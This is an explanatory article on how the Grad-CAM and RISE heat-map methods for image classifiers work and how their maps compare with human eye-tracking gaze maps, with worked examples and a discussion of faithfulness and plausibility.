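# Grad-CAM and RISE heat maps compared with human eye-tracking maps for image classifiers

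## What is being compared, and why?

Grad-CAM and RISE are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "sofa". Both produce a heat map, which scores each part of the photograph by its importance to the classifier's answer and shows high scores as bright areas. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well these maps agree with records of where people look in the same photographs.

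Grad-CAM and RISE maps show which parts of an image influenced a classifier's score, while gaze maps show how long people looked at each part. In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 62 people viewing 160 pictures, including eight photographs of horses. They also ran Grad-CAM and RISE on ResNet50, a widely used classifier, so each picture has three maps. If all three are bright around a horse's head, the Grad-CAM map shows that patterns the network detected there raised its score for "horse", which Grad-CAM works out from derivatives inside the network. The RISE map shows that the network gave "horse" a high probability, on average, when the head stayed visible in thousands of copies of the photograph with random parts hidden. The gaze map shows that people looked at the head for a long time.

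Dark areas also mean different things in the two kinds of map. Most of the classifiers in this literature process every part of a picture. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* that a dark area in a heat map therefore marks a part that the network processed as much as the rest but that did not contribute to the answer. People see sharply only in a small central area and have to move their eyes from place to place, so a dark area in a gaze map is somewhere the eyes did not rest. The viewer may still have used it, because people can grasp what kind of scene they are seeing at a glance, before their eyes move.

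### Inside the classifier

ResNet50 is a convolutional neural network. It passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter responds to one learned pattern, and its responses form a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records where the pattern appeared and how strongly. *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021) uses an anemone fish as an example. Early layers respond to things like the edge of an orange stripe, later ones to a pattern of orange and white stripes, and the last ones to whole parts such as a fin. Later layers record position less precisely. In two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, the last feature maps measure only 14 by 14 cells, according to *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), so each cell covers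 a sizeable patch of the photograph.

From its last feature maps the network computes one number per class, the class score. In its raw form this number is a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Grad-CAM starts from the logit and RISE from the probability. This matters because the probability of "horse" also depends on every other class. A patch of the picture that lowers the logit for "zebra" raises the probability of "horse" without changing the logit for "horse".

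The gradient of a class score is a set of derivatives, each giving the rate at which the score would change if one number inside the network rose slightly and the others stayed the same. If the derivative is 2, a rise of 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the score. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based method, so it measures the effect of small changes and needs access to the inside of the network. RISE, a perturbation-based method, makes large changes to the picture and records the network's output, so it needs access only to the input and output.

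A heat map is specific to a class as well as to a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use this property to examine a mistake. ResNet50 had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. A gaze map depends on the picture and the viewers' task but not on a class, so there is only one gaze map of the cat and the dog to compare with two quite different heat maps. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, deal with this by using the heat map for the class that the classifier predicted.

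### Two meanings of "saliency map"

Researchers who study classifier heat maps and researchers who study human gaze use the term "saliency map" to mean different things. The sense from vision research is older. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) traces it to a 1998 paper by Itti and colleagues, who meant a map that scores how conspicuous each location in the visual field is. *Influence of Image Classification Accuracy on Saliency Map Estimation* (2018) defines a saliency map as the probability density of human gaze over a picture. Neither definition requires a classifier. *DeepFix* (2015) describes a convolutional network that produces saliency maps, but the network predicts where people will look and does not name the object.

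In work on explaining classifiers, a saliency map is a heat map of the areas that played an important role in a model's decision (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023, *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*). This definition doesn't require a human viewer. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* moves within one paragraph from Itti's definition to the pixels that contribute to a network's classification, as if the second idea followed from the first. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) keeps them separate and treats it as an open question whether a model that predicts human gaze picks out regions useful to a classifier.

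According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), researchers still disagree about which question an explanatory saliency map should answer, since "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" may call for different maps. The term "attention map" is also ambiguous. Müller and colleagues use it for both people and networks, but warn that it does not mean the same thing in both cases.

From here on, a heat map is a map that Grad-CAM, RISE or a similar method computes from a classifier. A gaze map shows where people looked. Researchers make it by smoothing recorded fixations, which are periods, typically a few tenths of a second, when the eye rests on one place. Neither term includes the output of networks that predict gaze.

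### The horse and the watermark

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separate terms for two properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. For a heat map, that means how accurately it shows what the classifier's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and in research on images it has come to include how well a heat map agrees with what people attend to.

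One classifier recognised horses accurately by relying on a copyright tag in the photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs assembled for a contest. Averaged over all classes, the network was far better, with an average precision (a standard accuracy measure) of 72 per cent against 56. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6 and 80.5. But for a horse picture, the network's heat map lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried such a tag.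 *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed for years.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) then tested the heat map by experiment in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse when they cut the tag out, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

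So the map with the bright corner was faithful, though it looked wrong to a person. Someone who has to name the animal looks at the animal, so a gaze map of that photograph would presumably show almost nothing in the corner. If another method had highlighted the horse for the same classifier, its map would have looked right and scored well against gaze, but it would have been false. For the neural network, the same map would have been both plausible and faithful. To tell these cases apart, one has to change the picture, for example by cutting out the tag, because looking at the map or comparing it with gaze can't distinguish them.

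The heat maps in this story came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards through the model to the individual pixels, not from Grad-CAM or RISE. The classifier that relied on the watermark was not a convolutional network either. But in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), VGG16, which is a convolutional network, did the same when trained on the same collection. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) deliberately added shortcuts of this kind, including a coloured square in the corner that correlated with the correct class. Training that pushed the heat maps onto the object increased their agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points.

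A heat map may also be faithful and plausible when the classifier is bad. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. Grad-CAM showed that the output depended on the face and hairstyle. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, and the network had in effect learned to sort by gender. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent. People look at faces whatever the task, so a gaze map might have agreed fairly well with the original heat maps.

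Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but Stefani and colleagues use it to mean how closely heat maps match human gaze, which is plausibility.

### Why compare them at all

One reason for the comparison is to judge the explanation methods. Qi and colleagues describe human attention as a common benchmark for plausibility because people who classify a picture typically attend to the features they need for the judgement. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present similarity to human attention as a more objective measure than the usual alternative of asking people how good a map looks. They state their assumption that an explanation is good if it correlates with where people attend during visual tasks. The comparison also bears on trust, since Müller and colleagues cite evidence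 that people may lose trust in a network that uses areas which make no sense to them, even when it performs no worse.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who invented RISE, object to human benchmarks as a test of correctness. A classifier might detect cows by the grass around them. A correct heat map would then show the grass, but it would score badly against the regions that people mark as important. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it. Both objections apply when someone treats a good match with gaze as evidence that the heat map is faithful, but not when the comparison is used to measure plausibility.

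The other reason is to find out whether networks and people use the same parts of a picture. Van Dyck and colleagues note that earlier work had compared the two by their answers and internal activity but had neglected where in the picture the information came from. They gave 45 people and three convolutional networks the same twelve-category task, and expected the best match with gaze from a network whose filters cover progressively larger areas, as cells along the human visual pathway do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) addresses the same question with nearly 200,000 pictures, though its human maps show the features people believe are important and do not come from eye tracking. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, in this line of work, more accurate networks agreed less with people beyond a certain point. The most accurate,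 at 85.8 per cent on the ImageNet benchmark, was 22 per cent aligned with the human maps, no better than a network with 63 per cent accuracy.

The Grad-CAM paper includes an early comparison, for a network that answers questions about pictures. Across 1,374 question-picture pairs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human attention maps was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. But the correlation is weak, and it is not enough to tell whether the network used different regions than people did or Grad-CAM misidentified the regions the network used.

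Every comparison of this kind faces that ambiguity. Stefani and colleagues write the average match as

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\,S\big(\Phi(f, x, \hat{y}),\, G\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a picture, $\hat{y}$ the class that $f$ predicts for it, $\Phi$ the heat-map method, $G$ the gaze map and $S$ a measure of similarity, with the average running over pictures. A low value can come from $f$ or from $\Phi$. To compare methods one has to keep the classifier fixed, as Qi and colleagues did when they ran both Grad-CAM and RISE on ResNet50. To compare networks one has to keep the method fixed, as van Dyck and colleagues did with Grad-CAM. Stefani and colleagues changed both at once: they used Grad-CAM and two of its relatives for convolutional networks, and other methods for the two newer kinds of network in their study. Where their architectures differ in agreement with gaze, some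 of the difference may belong to the methods.

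## How does Grad-CAM compute a heat map?

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, multiplies each feature map of one convolutional layer by a weight and adds up the results. The weight depends on how strongly that feature map raises the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to whole parts of objects and its feature maps still record where those parts are. In many networks, the layers after it are fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input, and they do not preserve position.

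### From feature maps to heat map

The network first processes the picture as usual, in what is known as a forward pass. This gives the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^M$ of the last convolutional layer and the logit $z_c$ of the class to explain, say "horse". A backward pass then works out the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which leaves one weight per map:

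$$\alpha_m^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}$$

If the weight is positive, more activity in that map would on average raise the logit for "horse". If it is negative, more activity would lower it. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m^c A^m\Big)$$

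Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, skipping this step raised the error rate from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. The step produces many zeros, which affect some of the scores that compare heat maps with gaze maps.

At this point the heat map has only as many cells as a feature map. Interpolation enlarges it to the size of the picture by blending neighbouring cells, which gives a Grad-CAM map its soft outlines. These outlines reflect no detail inside the network. A final rescaling puts all values between 0 and 1.

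### An example with four cells

Suppose that the last convolutional layer has only two feature maps of four cells each. For the class "horse", the two passes give these activations and gradients:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&0\\-0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

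The gradients average 0.5 for $A^1$ and $-0.2$ for $A^2$. The weighted sum and the removal of negative values then give

$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.6\\1&-0.2\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the finished heat map the upper left cell is brightest and the lower left cell is half as bright.

Now multiply each activation by its own gradient, without averaging, and add the two results:

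$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left cell is now dark. If a single fully connected layer turns these eight activations into the logit, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the logit is the sum of the products plus a constant. All of the 4 comes from the upper left cell. Changing the 2 in the lower left of $A^1$ to zero would not change the logit, because its gradient is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted that cell because it applied the map's average weight of 0.5 there, which came from gradients elsewhere in the map.

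### Why Grad-CAM averages

The averaging goes back to an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only for networks with a particular ending. These networks reduce each feature map to its average (global average pooling) and pass the averages to one fully connected layer with weights $w_m^c$. Leaving out any constant, the logit is

$$z_c=\sum_m w_m^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^m_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_m w_m^c A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

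The expression in the large brackets is the CAM map. Its value at each cell, divided by $Z$, is exactly what that cell adds to the logit.

In such a network the derivative of $z_c$ is $w_m^c/Z$ at every cell of map $m$, so averaging over the cells gives the same value. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by $Z$, and the final rescaling removes that factor, so the two methods produce the same map apart from the ReLU. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers, such as VGG16, which has several fully connected layers. Using CAM on VGG16 requires replacing those layers and retraining. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the altered network misclassified 33.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original.

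### The case against averaging

In networks other than those CAM was made for, gradients can differ from cell to cell, and their average may misrepresent them. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) propose using the cell-by-cell multiplication from the example above instead, and call this method HiResCAM. They prove that for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly which cells raise the logit. Neither method is guaranteed to do this for networks ending in several fully connected layers.

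They also show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which all end in global average pooling. Qi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with RISE on one of these networks, ResNet50, so the criticism is much weaker for their comparison than for VGG16.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on a ResNet and a DenseNet, which they trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 after removing the pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was necessarily zero because it computes the true contributions. Forty-two crowd workers also compared the two kinds of map for 250 pairs of a picture and a class, without knowing which method had made which. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, 71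 per cent of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14 per cent the HiResCAM map, but for potted plants the figures were 22 and 68 per cent.

Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the hand-drawn outlines of objects than HiResCAM's did, averaging 31.8 per cent against 29.1 in the ResNet and 29.4 against 28.9 in the DenseNet. Like Petsiuk and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a measure of correctness because a network may rely on the background. Their results suggest that averaging can make a map more plausible but less faithful. A large, round patch on the object may well resemble a smoothed gaze map more than a map of the exact contributions does.

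#### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the criticism on networks that cannot use part of the picture. They began with a proof about a small network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. The fully connected layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are all zero, and the network's other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture is not black, including in the half that cannot affect the output. Random weights make the weighted sum positive about as often as negative, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. Because the proof assumes random weights, it is weak evidence about trained networks.

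The researchers trained a version of VGG16 with feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, permanently cutting the connections from the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. Cells in the remaining rows still respond to patches of the picture that extend below those rows, so only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent, had no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the cut.

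Their 200 test pictures each showed one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Half were spliced from two photographs, and half came from an image generator. They measured brightness in the strip as a fraction of brightness in the whole map, using the square root of the summed squares for both. An evenly bright map would score 0.49, and a correct map would score 0. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on the spliced pictures and 0.22 on the generated ones, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both.

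HiResCAM had a different fault. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the picture, although the network could use more than half of that area. The cell-by-cell product is exact for the cells of the feature map, but enlarging it to picture size treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it, when it depends on a much wider patch. Grad-CAM enlarges its map in the same way, so even where averaging does no harm, the map shows only roughly which pixels mattered.

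#### In defence of the average

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that averaging the gradients into one weight per feature map keeps more of the picture's layout in the heat map. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps dependably preserve that layout. Selvaraju and colleagues had given a similar reason for preferring the average gradient to the largest one. Using the largest one slightly worsened localisation.

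Cai's framework uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff by joining, taken over all possible joining orders. Here the players are the cells and the payoff is the class score. With a linear approximation to the score, a cell's Shapley value is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its gradient, which is HiResCAM. The theory therefore supports Draelos and Carin on how to divide the score among cells, and Cai accepts that averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, may sacrifice this property.

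The experimental part of the defence is stronger. Cai used heat maps to set how much of each picture stayed visible, and measured how far VGG16's confidence fell on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The average drop was 25.1 per cent for HiResCAM, but 22.4 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 20.4 per cent for XGrad-CAM, two variants of Grad-CAM that also use one weight per map. But a map that spreads further leaves more of the picture visible, so this test may reward the expansion that Draelos and Carin object to.

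### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues mainly tested whether Grad-CAM finds the object. On ImageNet, they kept the parts of each map above 15 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. When they counted only VGG16's first answer, Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 for CAM on its retrained network and 61.1 for a method based on pixel gradients. When they counted the network's five best answers, CAM did slightly better, with an error rate of 45.1 per cent against Grad-CAM's 46.4. These tests measure localisation, and they measure faithfulness only to the extent that the network relied on the object.

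A more direct test of faithfulness was to cover patches of 2,510 pictures and record how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces positive signals back to single pixels. Grad-CAM did best, but its correlation is still low for two measures of the same thing.

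The studies with people used a hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation to add fine detail. In one study, 43 crowd workers saw explanations for pictures that contained two kinds of object and had to identify which object each explanation was for. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly and guided backpropagation alone did not help. In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG16 and the less accurate AlexNet for pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour VGG16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

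The comparison with human attention in visual question answering, which found a correlation of 0.136, used plain Grad-CAM. Das and colleagues had collected its human maps in 2016 with a mouse rather than an eye tracker. They showed people a blurred picture and a question, and let them sharpen parts of the picture until they could answer. These maps show which areas people chose to inspect but not the quick, unplanned eye movements that a gaze map includes, so the correlation is not directly comparable with the eye-tracking results.

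### Sanity checks

A convincing heat map may have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that a simple edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces images much like those from some explanation methods. They propose two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. In both cases the network lacks the knowledge that the map is supposed to show, so the map should change.

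Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. This weakens the original studies with people, since Guided Grad-CAM, the hybrid that workers found helpful, gets much of its fine detail from something other than what the network has learned. By one similarity measure, though, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, were about as similar before and after randomisation as those of the two failing methods.

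Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the learned weights. The map can still be wrong, as the blind-strip experiment shows. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a clearer pass for a small plant-disease classifier. Randomising the classifier's last stages made its Grad-CAM maps nearly uniform.

### Faithfulness in recent studies

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) evaluated Grad-CAM and a concept-based method called CRAFT on 90 versions of three architectures, saved at different levels of accuracy. Explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt were more faithful than those of VGG16. We would expect this from the argument about averaging, although the networks differ in many other ways. One of the faithfulness measures showed no consistent relation to accuracy, so a more accurate classifier does not necessarily produce a more trustworthy map.

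Grad-CAM can also fail to highlight the relevant part of an image at all. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied it to a ResNet18 with added attention modules, trained to detect defects on silicon wafers. Some maps were almost entirely dark, and others were bright in a corner far from the defect. A map can be dark when the weighted sum is negative nearly everywhere, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

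Newer variants of Grad-CAM do not reliably improve on the original. In *AgroVisNet*, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 41.5 per cent when only the area marked by Grad-CAM stayed visible, and by 61.6 per cent with Grad-CAM++. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, cites ImageNet results in which the variant LIFT-CAM beat both methods in insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of their heat-map score and track the class score. The review concludes that no method is best in all cases.

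Checking whether a heat map highlights the object remains a poor substitute for such tests. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes highly accurate tumour classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps often missed the tumour. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used other tissue.

### Choosing a layer and a class

For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps of ResNet50 have 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. VGG16 has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Even these cells are too coarse for thin objects, which is how Selvaraju and colleagues explain maps that missed the frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to edges and textures that many classes share. In AlexNet and VGG16, maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less and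 less accurately, and in a 200-layer ResNet, maps from earlier layers no longer picked out the right animal.

The user also has to choose a class. Cai recommends the class that the network predicted, because using the true label mixes up the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the network. When ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the map for "hammerhead" marked only the tail, which suggests that the tail led to the error. But Grad-CAM will draw a map for any class, however improbable. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, in ways people couldn't see, until VGG16 gave a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that it showed an airliner. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible-looking map for a class may not show why the network gave its actual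 answer. The final rescaling also makes the map for a very improbable class as bright as the map for the predicted one.

Starting from the logit has a drawback too. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18's map for "tiger cat" also lit up the boxer. Using the probability $p_c$ instead fixes this. If $E_c$ is the logit-based map for class $c$ before the ReLU, the probability-based map is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

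which subtracts the maps of rival classes. The trouble is that when the network is nearly certain, every rival $p_k$ is close to zero and the whole map vanishes, as it did for an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with almost complete certainty. Cai therefore adds the logit and the logarithm of the probability and takes the gradient of the sum.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which Stefani and colleagues also compared with gaze, weight each feature map by testing how it affects the class score instead of using gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the picture, and bases the map's weight on the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the proportional drop in the class score as that map's weight. Both methods avoid noisy gradients but still apply one weight to a whole map, and both highlighted the blind strip almost as much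 as Grad-CAM did. They are also slow. Cai estimates that Score-CAM would need more than 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM needs 30 minutes.

### Transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM normally uses. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from all the other tokens to each token. By the last layer, a token may hold information from anywhere in the picture, so its position is a weaker guide to where the evidence was. Many of these networks also compute the class score from an extra token that belongs to no patch. In those networks, patch tokens taken after the last attention step don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero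 and a Grad-CAM map made from them is blank.

Some transformers suit Grad-CAM better. Cai applied it to the Swin family, which keeps its tokens on a grid and averages them before classifying, much as a ResNet does with its feature maps. For standard vision transformers, Stefani and colleagues used an attention-based method. It weights the attention between tokens in each layer by its gradient and its relevance to the class score, keeps the positive values, and multiplies the results across layers. The extra token's row in the resulting matrix gives one value per patch.

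*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout, a simpler heat-map method, on a network that combines convolutions with a transformer to outline foot ulcers in photographs. Across 200 photographs, Grad-CAM's maps aligned better with the wound. Attention rollout was slightly more faithful in insertion and deletion tests, and the difference was statistically significant.

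## How does RISE compute a heat map?

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each one by the class probability the classifier outputs for the masked picture. It needs only the classifier's input and output, so the procedure is the same for a ResNet, a vision transformer or a classifier running on another company's server. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore uses RISE as a control. If a method designed for one architecture is no more faithful than RISE on the same network, its access to the inside of the network has brought no benefit. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to a program that writes captions. They replaced the class probability with the probability of the next word and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in a street scene.

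### From random grids to heat map

For a picture 224 pixels wide and high, RISE first draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and randomly sets each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide), with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid by interpolation to 256 by 256 pixels, which makes it about one cell wider and higher than the picture. From a random position in this grid, it cuts out a mask of 224 by 224 pixels. Multiplying the picture by the mask leaves some areas unchanged, blacks out others and dims the transitions between them.

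The classifier then processes the masked picture, and RISE records the probability of the class to explain, say "horse". If $M_k$ is the $k$-th of $N$ masks and $p_k$ is the probability of "horse" for the picture under that mask, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,M_k(i)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the expected value of a mask at any pixel, which is 0.5 when half the cells stay visible on average. A mask that leaves the horse recognisable gets a large weight, which raises the scores of the pixels it kept visible.

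The formula has a simple reading if we ignore the interpolation and treat masks as containing only zeros and ones. Masks that hide pixel $i$ add nothing to the sum, and $\mathbb{E}[M]\,N$ is the number of masks that we expect to show it. The score is therefore an estimate of the average probability of "horse" when the pixel is visible:

$$S(i)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\,p \mid M(i)=1\,\big]$$

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove parts of the input, which output they examine and how they summarise the effect. In their classification, RISE replaces pixels with zeros, examines the prediction and scores each pixel by its "mean when included", the average prediction over the masks that leave it visible. Occlusion, an older method, also uses zeros and examines the prediction, but it slides a single patch across the picture and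 scores each region by how much the prediction changes when only that region is hidden. This can fail when two parts can substitute for each other. In a photograph of two horses, hiding either one may hardly lower the probability of "horse". Some of RISE's masks hide both horses, and the resulting low probabilities reduce the average for the background pixels left visible, but not for either horse.

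Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for starting from a small grid instead of hiding single pixels. Slight changes to many separate pixels can make a network's output change erratically. There are also $2^{50{,}176}$ ways to hide or keep the pixels of such a picture but only $2^{49}$ ways to fill the grid, so the same number of random masks gives a better estimate with the grid. The interpolation avoids hard edges in the masked pictures and makes the heat map smooth. The random shift moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask.

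### Six masks on four cells

Suppose that a picture has only four cells. The probability of "horse" is 0.9 if cells 1 and 2 are both visible, 0.5 with cell 1 alone, 0.3 with cell 2 alone and 0.1 with neither. Cells 3 and 4 have no effect. There are six masks that keep exactly two cells:

| Visible cells | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

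Each cell is visible in three masks, so its score is the average of three probabilities:

$$S(1)=\frac{0.9+0.5+0.5}{3}=0.63,\qquad S(2)=\frac{0.9+0.3+0.3}{3}=0.50,\qquad S(3)=S(4)=\frac{0.5+0.3+0.1}{3}=0.30$$

Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range gives 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

Before this rescaling, the irrelevant cells score 0.30 rather than zero because the pictures that show them often also show cell 1 or cell 2. In a real map, the rescaling brings only the lowest pixel to zero. Sampling noise leaves the rest of the background somewhat above zero, which affects some measures of similarity to gaze maps.

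The background level also varies greatly between pictures. In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020), RISE scores ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 for one traffic sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another, so no single threshold separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. To correct for this, they subtract the average class probability when a pixel is hidden from the average when it is visible. An irrelevant pixel then scores zero, and a pixel that lowers the class probability scores below zero. In one of their maps for "suit", the area around the necktie was negative.

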